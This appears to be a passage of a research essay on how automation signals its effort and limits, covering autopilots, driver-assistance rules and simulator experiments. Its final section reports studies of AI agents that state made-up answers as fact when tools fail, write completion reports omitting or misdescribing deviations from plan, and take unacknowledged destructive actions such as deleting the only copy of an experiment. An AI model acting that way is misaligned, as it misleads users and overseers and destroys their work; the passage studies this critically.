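The simplest feedback reports activity. A cockpit could play a sound whenever the pitch trim moves, for instance, but Woods and Sarter think this would probably give too much information, since trim also moves during normal flight. They want signals for three more specific situations: when the automation is having trouble coping, when it is taking extreme action or nearing the limit of its authority, and when two parties are competing for the same control surface, as the pilots and the autopilot nearly did at Nagoya with the elevator and the trim.

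Having trouble and approaching a limit often go together, but they require different measurements. In turbulence, an autopilot may make large corrections in both directions while the aircraft still rocks. It is having trouble, but its average correction is close to zero. With a fuel imbalance, it may hold the wings almost level while using 80 percent of its authority. A designer can detect trouble from the size of the deviations and the variation in the correction, and an approaching limit from the average correction and how fast it is growing.

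Neither measurement shows what the automation is set to do next. The 747 that failed to start its descent was flying steadily and had plenty of authority left. To prevent that surprise, the display would have had to show the next planned action, or show that none was planned.

### Salience, timing and amount

Once designers know what to signal, they have to choose how strongly the signal should attract attention, when it should appear and how much information it should include. Woods and Sarter recommend building prototypes and adjusting all three according to how crews perform.

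The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which advises manufacturers on the approval of autopilots and related systems, suggests matching a signal's salience (its power to attract attention) to the event. When an armed mode becomes active, a box or flashing label might appear for about ten seconds, and designers should reserve sounds for special cases. If the automation steps in because the aircraft is too slow, the crew should get both a visual alert and a sound. But salience also depends on what else is happening. A sound that works in a quiet cockpit may have little effect during an emergency like Lion Air 610, when the stick shaker and several other alerts were already active.

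A signal has to arrive early enough for someone to notice it, understand it and act. It can also arrive too early or interrupt more urgent work. If a fuel imbalance will not become a problem for half an hour, the message can wait until the pilots finish a radio call. Woods and Sarter's example of bad timing is a loud warning that starts during a difficult situation, so the crew's first concern is to silence it.

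The right amount of detail depends partly on what the machine can detect. "Roll correction 40 percent" is accurate but leaves the pilot to work out what it means. "Fuel leak" would be more useful if true, but an autopilot can't identify a leak from its own correction. The FAA lists uneven icing, fuel imbalance and uneven thrust as possible causes of a lasting roll correction. A message could report the growing correction and suggest checking all three.

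### Why simple alarms fail

A threshold alarm is off below a fixed value and on above it. Woods and Sarter object that designers often set the threshold so that the alarm sounds too early or too late. The masking model shows why the right threshold is hard to choose. An autopilot using 60 percent of its authority may be minutes or seconds from its limit, depending on how fast the disturbance is growing, or it may never reach the limit if the growth has stopped. An alarm set at 60 percent would sound the same in all three cases.

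Lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms, which can greatly outnumber the real ones when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs on 1 flight in 1,000 and the alarm always detects it, but the alarm also sounds on 1 percent of the flights without the fault. In 100,000 flights, there are 100 real alarms. The other 99,900 flights produce 999 false ones, so only 100 of the 1,099 alarms are real, or about 9 percent. In general, if p is the share of flights with the fault, h the chance of detecting it and f the chance of a false alarm on a flight without it, then

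share of alarms that are real = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

A pilot who makes 28 flights a month would get three or four false alarms a year and one real alarm about every three years. Ten independent alarms of this quality would produce about 34 false alarms a year. Woods and Sarter therefore warn against adding a separate alarm for each problem that comes up. Each one may seem reasonable, but together they make it harder for a crew to focus on what matters.

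Reducing false alarms from 1 percent of flights to 0.1 percent would raise the share of alarms that are real from 9 percent to half. Better detection can't raise that share, because the alarm in this example already catches every fault. But if the designer reduces false alarms by raising the threshold, the alarm will sound later and may miss some faults.

A likelihood alarm is a partial remedy. It has several levels that indicate how probable a fault is, instead of being only on or off. Suppose strong evidence accompanies 70 of the 100 real faults but only 30 of the 999 false alarms. If the designer gives these cases a prominent alarm and the rest a quieter signal, 70 percent of the prominent alarms will be real, compared with only 3 percent of the quieter signals.

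The crew now has good reason to respond quickly to the prominent alarm. But 30 of the real faults produce only the quieter signal, which a crew may learn to ignore. Ignoring it matters less when a fault grows slowly, because the evidence strengthens and the signal can move up a level while there is still time to act.

### A staged signal for a growing disturbance

Woods and Sarter ask for gradual escalation instead of a single alarm, but they don't specify a design. Here is one for the autopilot in the masking model, where the disturbance grows by 2 percentage points a minute and the autopilot reaches its limit after 50 minutes.

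The first stage is a small gauge that always shows the roll correction, with a mark for its value ten minutes earlier. The second is a short message that appears when the one-minute average of the correction has stayed above 30 percent for five minutes and is still growing. The third is a caution that appears when the projected time to the limit falls to ten minutes.

| Time | Authority in use | Bank | Signal |
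|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0%, then rising | 0°, then rising | Gauge with a mark for ten minutes earlier, no sound |
| About 20 minutes | 40% | 0.8° | Message and soft tone: "Roll correction still increasing. Check fuel, engines and ice." |
| About 40 minutes | 80% | 1.6° | Caution and louder sound: "Autopilot reaches roll limit in about 10 minutes." |
| 50 minutes | 100% | 2° | Autopilot at its limit |

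The message comes half an hour before the limit, while the bank is still less than one degree. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot then, the aircraft starts rolling at 4 degrees a second, compared with 8 at the caution. The crew doesn't have to act on the message, so if it is false they lose only the few seconds it takes to check the instruments. The caution is more disruptive, so it should require stronger evidence.

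When a fault grows quickly, the system has to skip the message and go straight to the caution. If the disturbance grows by 2 points a second, the autopilot saturates after 50 seconds, long before the five-minute condition is met. The design therefore also needs a quicker measurement, such as the average over five seconds. If the caution appeared once that average was rising rapidly and had passed 50 percent, it would come after about 27 seconds and leave the pilot about 22 seconds to respond.

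### How turbulence misleads the signal

Suppose gusts make the correction swing 40 percentage points left and right every few seconds. A simple alarm set at 30 percent would sound repeatedly, although nothing is wrong with the aircraft. The FAA's guidance counts moderate turbulence as a normal condition, so pilots would soon regard such an alarm as a nuisance. Averaging the correction over a minute solves most of this problem, because the swings cancel out.

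The swings still matter, because they use up some of the remaining authority. If the average correction is 60 percent and strong gusts add another 40, the autopilot briefly reaches its limit with each one. With the slowly growing disturbance, it first reaches that limit after 30 minutes instead of 50. The gauge should show the recent range of the correction as well as its average, and the projection should use the peaks.

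Turbulence also makes the projection less certain. Suppose averaging over a minute doesn't fully remove the effect of gusts, so each average can be off by 3 points either way. The change between consecutive minutes could then be off by 6 points, three times the real growth of 2 points. Over ten minutes the error shrinks to 0.6 points a minute, so the measured growth would be between 1.4 and 2.6 points a minute. An autopilot at 60 percent would have 20 minutes left in smooth air, but the estimate could be anywhere from 15 to 29 minutes. A display that showed "15 to 30 minutes" would be more accurate than one that counted down from 20.

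The five-second average is more prone to false cautions, since a long gust can look like the start of a fast-growing fault. A longer average would reduce them but give less warning of real faults.

Turns and changes of speed also require ordinary corrections. The automation could calculate the correction that a turn should need and report only how far the actual correction differs from it. This would be better than switching the signals off during turns, because the Comair aircraft was turning when it rolled out of control.

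Requiring a second source of evidence can also reduce false cautions. Suppose the system issues a caution only if the roll correction and the fuel gauges both indicate an imbalance. If each independently gives a false indication on 1 percent of flights, both will do so on only 0.01 percent. If a real fault occurs on 1 flight in 1,000 and both always indicate it, the share of cautions that are real rises from 9 percent to 91 percent. In practice, the same conditions might cause false indications in both, so the improvement would be smaller. The system would also miss icing, which doesn't affect the fuel gauges, so it would still need the autopilot's limit to trigger a caution by itself.

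### Signals that come from the work itself

Some feedback needs no message or alarm. In *The Design of Future Things*, a keynote talk to driving researchers, Norman proposed "natural interaction", in which people and machines stay continually aware of each other's activities without annoyance. He wanted designers to use sights, sounds and touch that closely match what the machine and its surroundings are doing.

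On a Boeing 737, for example, the thrust levers move forward when the autothrottle adds power, and the engines get louder. A pilot can notice either signal while looking at something else, and neither interrupts a conversation. On an Airbus A320, the levers stay still while the automation changes the thrust, so the pilots have to rely more on the engine displays and engine sound.

Natural signals have no threshold to set, but people can still miss or misinterpret them. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the thrust levers moved to idle, but the crew expected idle thrust on a steep approach. On the 737 MAX, the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel.

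The turned control wheel in Norman's fuel leak case was also a natural signal, but a slow one. If an autopilot takes 50 minutes to turn the wheel through 23 degrees, the wheel moves about as fast as the hour hand of a clock, which is too slow for anyone to see. This is why the gauge in the staged design has a mark showing its reading from ten minutes earlier. Natural signals work best for changes that happen within a few seconds.

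### What the aircraft rules require

US rules require more information about an autopilot's mode than about how hard it is working. As of June 2026, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations requires cockpit indications of the current mode, any armed modes, and mode transitions and reversions. It also requires a visual and audible warning to each pilot after the autopilot disengages.

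The rule also requires that disengaging the autopilot, even in rare conditions or after a failure, not cause a disturbance that takes exceptional skill, alertness or strength to handle. But it doesn't require any indication of the autopilot's effort or remaining authority.

The FAA had known about the problem for years. In an earlier memo on autopilot hazards, it listed interactions between pilots and autopilots that left aircraft dangerously out of trim. It also noted that it had asked an advisory committee to propose changes to the rule, and the present version dates from 2006.

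The FAA's guidance goes further than the rule, in a section headed "bark before bite". It describes autopilots that operated normally, up to the limit of their authority, for long periods while the crews were unaware of the danger. This is very close to Norman's argument. The guidance advises manufacturers to consider an alert when an autopilot holds a lasting roll or pitch correction, early enough for the crew to take over before it disconnects. It exempts functions that hold such a correction on purpose, for example to compensate for a failed engine.

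This advice covers the last stage of the staged design, but not the quiet gauge or the projected time to the limit, and it lets the manufacturer set the thresholds. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C, incl. Change 1* (2016) presents the guidance as one acceptable way to comply with the rule, so a manufacturer could propose another.

Under the guidance, autopilot trim should also not work against a pilot who is pushing on the controls, as it did at Nagoya. When a pilot switches off the steering symbols, their disappearance is not enough of a signal, because they can disappear for other reasons. The system should also clearly indicate the short levelling-off phase that caught out the pilot at Bangalore.

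A broader rule, adopted by the FAA in 2013, covers all the equipment that pilots use from their seats. *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* says the rule is meant to reduce crew errors that result from design and to help crews detect and manage the errors they still make. As of August 2026, the eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously wherever this matters to the operation, and to let the crew intervene.

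The awareness requirement is narrower. Controls and displays must keep pilots aware of the effects of their own actions, if safety depends on it. This could cover the mode change at Bangalore, which followed from the pilot's altitude selection. It doesn't clearly cover an autopilot that compensates for a fuel leak, because the crew didn't cause the correction. A regulator could still argue that such an autopilot isn't predictable, or that the crew needs to know about the correction to do its job, but the rule doesn't mention the autopilot's effort or limits.

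### What the driver-assistance rules require

For cars, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The regulation is in some ways closer to Woods and Sarter's criteria than the aircraft rules are. If the system detects that the car is approaching one of its boundaries, meaning the limits or conditions within which it can help, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time". It must also indicate ongoing and intended manoeuvres. After a failure, it must reduce its assistance gradually where that is safe, much like the gradual handover in the masking model.

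However, the manufacturer defines the boundaries. A system that is steering harder and harder against a crosswind has to report this only if the manufacturer has made it a boundary and the system can detect it. If the system can't detect a boundary, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that this doesn't make the system unsafe. The driver can read about that boundary in the information supplied with the car, but gets no signal while driving.

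The regulation requires staged warnings based on the driver's attention, not on the system's difficulty. Above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away for five seconds gets a request to look back at the road. A stronger request follows within three seconds, and within another five seconds the car instructs the driver to take control. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop no later than 18 seconds after the driver looked away. The system can skip stages, as the staged autopilot signal does when a fault grows quickly.

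These rules are changing quickly. Under the 2024 text, systems were to give at least three seconds' notice, where possible, of manoeuvres they start by themselves. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, a supplement later removed references to such manoeuvres because nobody had yet proposed approving them under that text. A separate series of amendments, binding from September 26, 2025 (United Nations, 2025), added provisions for these manoeuvres and for systems that can skip hands-on requests (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). A UN committee adopted another series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

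The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, opposes the newest series. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that drivers can take their hands off the wheel on motorways while the car overtakes without asking them to confirm. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records a similar concern from Norway's representative, who welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought the extensions might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to fix safety problems.

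ETSC's main objection is that the safeguard checks whether the driver is looking ahead, but a driver can watch the road while thinking about something else and be unready to take over. The introduction to the 2024 regulation acknowledges that driver monitoring can't directly assess whether a person is mentally engaged.

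## What have experiments with communicative feedback found?

Researchers can test whether a signal helps by giving similar people the same automation, varying the signals about its actions, and comparing the results. A signal may help people notice a change, understand its cause or recover from it, but it may not help with all three. In the 1990 Bangalore crash, a pilot could have seen the new mode label without realising that the engines would stay at idle, or could have realised this too late to climb away.

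### Vibrations on a pilot's wrist

Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested whether pilots would notice more mode changes if they could feel them. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes how 21 flight instructors flew a simulator in which the automation changed its own settings. A third had only visual signals, a third had only vibrations from a device worn like a wristwatch, and a third had both. The group with only visual signals noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the other two noticed nearly all of them. The pilots with the device responded in about two seconds instead of five in one case, but were only about a second faster for most events.

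Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* reports that the researchers also varied the pilots' workload. The vibrations had the clearest advantage when pilots were busy managing the automation. The vibrations did not make pilots worse at following the flight path or spotting other aircraft, so they seem to have taken little attention away from the rest of the work.

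The main drawback was that pilots sometimes missed a vibration while using that arm for something else, such as moving the controls. Vibration from the aircraft could also hide the signal. The device might therefore have helped little on Lion Air 610, where the captain was working the controls while his stick shaker was running.

The device could also signal which of two kinds of change had happened by vibrating on the inner or outer side of the wrist. Pilots misinterpreted only 7 of 168 changes (about 4 percent). But an airliner has far more than two modes, and a busy pilot could tell apart only a few places on the wrist, so a vibration would mostly prompt pilots to look at the mode label. That would not have been enough for the nine pilots in the 747-400 study who looked at the label and did nothing.

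### Lights at the edge of vision

People are good at noticing movement and changes in brightness at the edge of their vision. Mark Nikolic and Sarter used this in a second simulator experiment with instructor pilots. They compared ordinary mode labels with a more prominent version and with a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. Pilots noticed significantly more mode changes with either of the new signals, again without doing worse at their other tasks. They still missed a considerable number, and Sarter considers vibration more effective.

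A follow-up experiment found a likely reason. A light that suddenly appears is much harder to notice against a moving background of similar colours, and modern cockpit displays usually have such a background. The strip might therefore work less well in a real cockpit than on a plainer screen.

The colour of the light showed which of two changes had happened. Pilots missed many of the 576 changes altogether but misidentified only one, so those who noticed the light almost never confused the two colours.

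Sarter describes this research as mainly about the first step, getting a person's attention. The research leaves open whether pilots who notice a change more often also understand why it happened or correct the aircraft's path sooner.

### Showing the limits of cruise control

Adaptive cruise control has limited braking power. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) cites an earlier experiment in which drivers approaching stationary traffic did not step in because they believed the system could handle it. Seppelt and Lee designed a display to show drivers how close the system was to its limit.

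A small screen on the dashboard showed a yellow shape that changed continuously. Its vertical position depended on the time headway, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's speed. Its width depended on how quickly the gap was closing, and its height depended on how soon the cars would collide at their current speeds. Dashed lines marked the point where the system would reach its braking limit of 0.28 g, which slows a car by about 10 km/h every second.

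Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, 30 metres behind another. The headway is 30/20 = 1.5 seconds. If the car ahead slows to 15 metres a second, the gap closes at 5 metres a second and the cars will collide in 6 seconds. The height of the shape is proportional to the inverse of this time, so it grows faster as the collision gets closer, doubling when the time falls to 3 seconds and again at 1.5.

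Twenty-four drivers used a simulator, some with this display and some without it. In heavy traffic, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than cruise control could. Drivers with the display braked more often and reacted sooner. Their reaction times stayed about the same however severe the failure was, while the other drivers took longer to react to more severe failures. Drivers with the display had no collisions, and the others had five.

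Five collisions are too few to settle much. If the display made no difference, and each collision was equally likely in either group, all five would happen in the same group one time in 16, because 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. Seppelt and Lee report a probability of 2.5 percent, using an approximate test that works better with larger numbers. Both calculations are valid only if the collisions were independent, which they would not be if one driver had several. The braking results are stronger evidence because they include many more events.

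Seppelt and Lee also classified 163 occasions when drivers switched from cruise control to manual control as safe or unsafe. In traffic, drivers with the display made 16 safe interventions and 35 unsafe ones, compared with 6 safe and 31 unsafe by drivers without it. The display seems to have added early interventions without reducing late ones, although some of the drivers who intervened late may not have intervened at all without it.

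The display also helped people keep a steady distance when they controlled the speed themselves, so some of its benefit must have come from showing the gap to the car ahead more clearly, which has nothing to do with automation. To isolate the effect of showing the system's limits, researchers could give one group the full display and another the same display without the dashed lines.

### Continuous information compared with warnings

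In *Keeping the driver in the loop*, Seppelt and Lee (2019) compared continuous information about cruise control with separate warnings, a harder test than comparing a display with no display. Their 48 drivers again used a simulator. Those with continuous information made better choices about when to rely on the system and more often acted before a failure became serious. They also understood the system better, a rarer finding than faster detection.

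This supports Woods and Sarter's objection to simple alarms. A driver can learn which situations are difficult for cruise control by repeatedly seeing it approach its limit, whereas a warning comes only after something has gone wrong.

In a second experiment, Seppelt and Lee compared a visual display, an auditory display, and a combination of the two, and the combination worked best. They caution that the demands of continuous information depend on which sense it uses and how complex it is. A driver has to look away from the road to read a screen. Their first study did little to measure the effect of this because its other task, listening to descriptions of restaurants and answering questions aloud, did not require the driver to look at anything.

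### Showing that the machine is unsure

A machine can also signal that its information may be unreliable. In some drives in Seppelt and Lee's first experiment, rain weakened the radar, and cruise control sometimes lost the car ahead and sped up towards 55 miles an hour. The yellow shape faded to grey as the rain got heavier, and froze while the radar could not detect the car.

The feedback had no statistically significant effect on how drivers responded to the failures. One reason may be that drivers could see the rain and tended not to use cruise control in it. The system could fail only while it was switched on, so there were just 46 braking responses to compare. A signal of uncertainty should be more useful when the cause is hidden, such as dirt on a sensor, but the experiment did not test this.

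Sarter reports that likelihood alarms help people with a heavy workload decide whether to interrupt what they are doing. But these alarms indicate the probability of a fault, and a machine may be close to its limit without having one.

### When steering fails without a warning

Researchers on automated driving call it a "silent failure" when the automation stops steering properly, or misses a hazard, without warning the driver. Several experiments have measured how people cope without any feedback. Louw, Kuo and Romano (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, studied simulated failures with and without a visual non-driving-related task (NDRT). Drivers doing the task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often.

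In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and Sheppard (2020) found that response times depended on how severe the steering failure was and on the driver's mental workload. They also varied between drivers and from one occasion to the next. Designers therefore can't rely on a single figure for how long people need to take over.

Watching the road does not guarantee a correct response either, according to TU Dresden (2022), a study conducted with the vehicle inspection company DEKRA. The researchers thought the subject had received too little attention, since less than a tenth of published papers dealt with failures of this kind.

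Silent failures are hard to give feedback about, because a car that has not detected a pedestrian can't report that it has missed one. But it can show the driver where it is about to go and what it has detected, so that the driver can notice what is missing.

### What the car has detected and what it plans

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected. Another saw a green line along the path the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver then met six silent failures, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. In these failures, a box was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both.

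The results were mixed. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation about 0.6 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale that went up to 7. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more. But the type of display had no statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Daylight and a clearly visible hazard made takeovers more likely. Drivers who saw both kinds of information reported lower awareness than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the view was too cluttered.

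Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect in their statistical model, in which the displays raised awareness and higher awareness went with more successful takeovers. However, drivers filled in the awareness questionnaire after each event, so those who had just caught a hazard might have rated their awareness higher because they had succeeded. The awareness score would then be partly a result of the takeover rather than a cause of it. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

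The lack of a direct effect is weak evidence too. Only 12 drivers used each display, and the researchers calculated that the experiment had a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path on the windscreen improved responses to silent failures.

The increase in trust may not be an advantage. The green line could run straight through a pedestrian, so drivers who understood it should sometimes have trusted the car less. If a display makes people more comfortable without making them more likely to step in, it could encourage the complacency that Norman warned about in 2014. This experiment did not find that the display made takeovers worse, but it was too small to rule that out.

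The study also counted any takeover as successful if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way before the collision. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event, so the results don't show how many drivers would have avoided the pedestrian.

### Feeling the machine's effort through the wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor and a driver turn the same steering wheel together. With relaxed arms, the driver feels the wheel turn as the automation steers. If the driver disagrees, they can grip harder to override the automation, and will feel it push back. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, see this as a way to provide the continuous communication that many design guidelines call for. In the masking model, the driver can feel the correction u as well as see the car's position on the road.

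Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, describe a wheel of this kind. The automation calculates the steering angle it wants, and the command to the motor depends on the difference between that angle and the actual one:

motor command = 40 × (difference) + 80 × (difference added up over time)

Suppose a driver holds the wheel 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, away from the automation's target angle. The command starts at 40 × 0.1 = 4 volts. If the target stays the same, the command rises to 4 + 80 × 0.1 × 1 = 12 volts after one second. The driver therefore feels a light push when the disagreement is small, and a stronger one if it lasts. This resembles Woods and Sarter's gradual escalation, but without a separate alarm.

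The experiment compared this wheel with two other schemes. With "autopilot", the same automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. With "active safety", the driver steered until the automation took over to avoid a collision. Eleven people drove a simulated course at 10 metres a second, past obstacles they could see from 40 metres away. In each run of ten obstacles, the researchers hid two from the driver and two from the automation. The table shows how many obstacles the drivers hit.

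| Type of obstacle | Haptic shared control | Autopilot | Active safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to both | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Hidden from the driver | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| Hidden from the automation | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Total | 6 of 330 | 10 of 330 | 22 of 330 |

Haptic shared control had the fewest hits, but the overall difference between the three schemes was not statistically significant. Most of the difference in the totals came from obstacles hidden from the driver, where active safety did badly. The row for obstacles hidden from the automation matters most for a supervisor, and it shows no advantage for haptic shared control over the autopilot. The driver can feel a planned turn through the wheel, but the automation doesn't plan a turn around an obstacle it hasn't detected.

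Drivers started to steer around obstacles an average of 0.86 metres earlier with haptic shared control than with the autopilot, which is less than a tenth of a second at 10 metres a second. They also passed obstacles more closely, with less unnecessary sideways movement. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that haptic shared control gave the best overall performance. This fairly describes the averages, but it is a strong conclusion to draw from 11 people.

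The experiment also can't separate the effect of feeling the machine's steering from the effect of taking part in it. Drivers had to keep both hands on the wheel with haptic shared control but could let go with the autopilot. If they responded earlier with shared control, it may have been because they were still helping to steer. A better test of the feedback would have drivers steer with the motor in both conditions but feel its push in only one.

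Shared steering carries the risk that the driver and the automation work against each other. Drivers can also come to depend on the guidance, so they may steer less accurately for a short time if it suddenly stops.

### From noticing to recovering

Better detection doesn't lead to an equal improvement in recovery. A simple model is

chance of recovery = (chance of noticing) × (chance of understanding after noticing) × (chance of recovering after understanding)

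Suppose a vibration raises the chance of noticing a problem from 83 percent to 100 percent. If half of those who notice the problem understand it, and 80 percent of those who understand it recover, the chance of recovery rises by only 7 percentage points, from 33 percent to 40 percent. The 50 and 80 percent figures are invented, and the model is too strict in requiring understanding for recovery, because people can sometimes recover without it, as when a driver brakes without knowing why cruise control failed to.

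The model also shows that if pilots already notice nearly every change but understand few of them, a stronger signal will achieve very little.

*Body and Soul* (2026) provides an example of good detection and poor recovery in robots, although the supervisor was an AI model and not a person. It describes a system that raises an alert when a robot stops making progress and lets the supervising model intervene. In 48 scenes, the robot failed both with and without supervision, and the supervisor had intervened in 46 of them. In an audit of earlier runs, the robot recovered from only 11 of 35 failed attempts after an intervention. Recovery usually failed at the corrective grasp, the second attempt or the handover afterwards. The supervisor could also misjudge the problem, and once told a robot to fetch a spatula it was already using.

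People can also miss a robot's failures. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026), users of a service robot could press a button to make it change its plan. The button worked for failures the robot could not detect, but some users did not notice anything was wrong and never pressed it. Younger users also found it hard to predict the robot's next action and to judge when to step in. The study recommends an interface that makes the robot's behaviour clear at a glance, but did not test one.

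### Expectation and annoyance

Participants in these experiments had unusually good reasons to pay attention. Seppelt and Lee's first study allowed for 44 failures in a 20-minute drive, whereas a real driver may go for months without one. Bhardwaj and colleagues told their drivers that the automation would miss two of every ten obstacles, and Wang and colleagues let theirs practise on a silent failure first. People who expect trouble are more likely to look for it, like the crews in Chapman's incapacitation drills. The benefits on the road may therefore be smaller than those measured, because a driver who expects no trouble might ignore a display, or larger, because that driver might need it more.

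Simulators also remove the physical danger, and few of these studies lasted long enough to show whether a signal becomes annoying. The service-robot study found that users interacted with the robot more often when they had the button, but felt less anxious. That is encouraging, but the users chose when to press the button, whereas signals from a machine can come at a bad moment.

Sarter describes an experiment by McFarlane on how interruptions affect other work. When people had to respond to an interruption immediately, they did so promptly but made more mistakes in the task they had been doing. When they could choose when to respond, they were more accurate on continuous tasks but risked responding too late. A test that records only how quickly people respond to a signal would miss the mistakes the signal causes in their other tasks.

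Sklar and Sarter's experiment can't show whether pilots would still respond to a wrist device after months of frequent vibrations. Suppose the device vibrates for every mode change the pilot did not directly command, and each flight has five. The pilots in de Boer and Hurts's survey reported about one surprise in every 110 flights, so they would feel about 550 vibrations for each surprise. Most of the vibrations would signal changes the pilots already expected, such as levelling off at the target altitude.

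## Can automation that uses language supply the missing feedback?

AI agents are programs that use language models to plan tasks and carry them out with software tools. Woods (2025) applied the critique of cockpit automation to these agents in a December talk, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. He expects agents to misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, with larger consequences as the agents become more capable. The main danger he describes is still the literal-minded machine.

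Much of Woods's evidence still comes from aircraft. He summarizes a 2025 reanalysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which found that one automatic system can hide another's faults and, by compensating for them, bring the aircraft into a state that is harder to recover from. Crews may not learn that the automation's configuration has changed, and they may receive control late and abruptly. The earlier critique made all of these points. Woods now puts more weight on the number of machines involved, because people increasingly monitor automation that monitors other automation. He wants diagrams that show what each software agent will do next.

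Norman thought good feedback would require "a monitoring of its own monitoring abilities" and a machine that could raise problems as a colleague would. Unlike the aircraft in those cases, AI agents can describe their work in sentences, and one can easily write "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". For the remark to help, the agent has to notice the difficulty and report it truthfully, without being asked, and while someone can still act. Studies from 2026 suggest that agents can fail at any one of these requirements while meeting the others.

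### Noticing the difficulty

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. AI judges then searched the agent's later written reasoning for any sign that it had noticed the mistake, and found none in 38.5 percent of these runs. When agents did notice, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

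The judges could count only what an agent wrote, so they would have missed any mistake it detected but did not mention. The figures also leave out the failed runs most like Norman's fuel leak, the roughly 43 percent in which trouble built up gradually and no single mistake was decisive.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined which faults go unnoticed. They gave four agents tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and deliberately made one of the tools fail. The table shows how the runs ended for three of the nine kinds of fault.

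| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer, or a report that the data were unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but plausible data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run with incomplete data, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the right answer was 48,750. A refused request is easy to notice, but a shortened table looks normal to an agent that doesn't know how many rows to expect.

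Telling the agents never to make up a value only reduced wrong answers stated as fact from 17.3 to 13.7 percent of all runs. In runs with incomplete data, the share rose from 38 to 40 percent, because the instruction can't help an agent that has not detected that data is missing.

Kaynar and colleagues also tried something close to Norman's second level of monitoring. A stronger AI model monitored the agent, and ordinary program code compared the numbers in its answer with what the tools had returned. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent, and wrong ones stated as fact fell to 10.8 percent. The gain was smaller with incomplete data, where wrong answers fell from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. The monitoring model intervened only after an error had appeared, and it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data.

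None of the four agents used the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current agents may do better. The results are also somewhat encouraging for Norman's idea. Without a special program for each fault, the best of the four, DeepSeek-V4, reached the right answer in 68 percent of runs across all nine kinds of fault. It still stated a wrong answer in 27 percent of the runs with incomplete data.

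### Mentioning it unasked

Coding agents usually write a short report when they finish. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with logs of the agents' actions, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions from real software projects. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of these omissions are harmless, since a typical session had 59 actions and readers don't want a report as long as the log.

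More importantly, the reports omitted nearly as much when the work was sound as when it was not. The share of omitted actions was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A supervisor could therefore learn almost nothing about the quality of the work from how much a report left out, much as the first officer on Cape Cod could learn nothing from his captain's silence.

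When an agent followed its original plan, its report also matched its actions. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead. This matters because a change of plan is one of the first things a supervisor would want to hear about. However, the comparison used only six broad types of action, so it can't show that any particular statement was false.

Some omissions were more serious. In a safety audit of all their runs, Rahman and colleagues flagged 65 unsafe actions, mostly destructive operations on files, data or databases. The agents acknowledged no risk in 97 percent of them. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still counted its task as solved. Such actions were rare, and their exact number is uncertain because the two AI judges disagreed about them more than about anything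 else.

### Saying it in time

A truthful message after the deletion would not have restored the experiment. Rahman and colleagues classified 75 percent of the unsafe actions as irreversible, so a final report comes too late for most of them.

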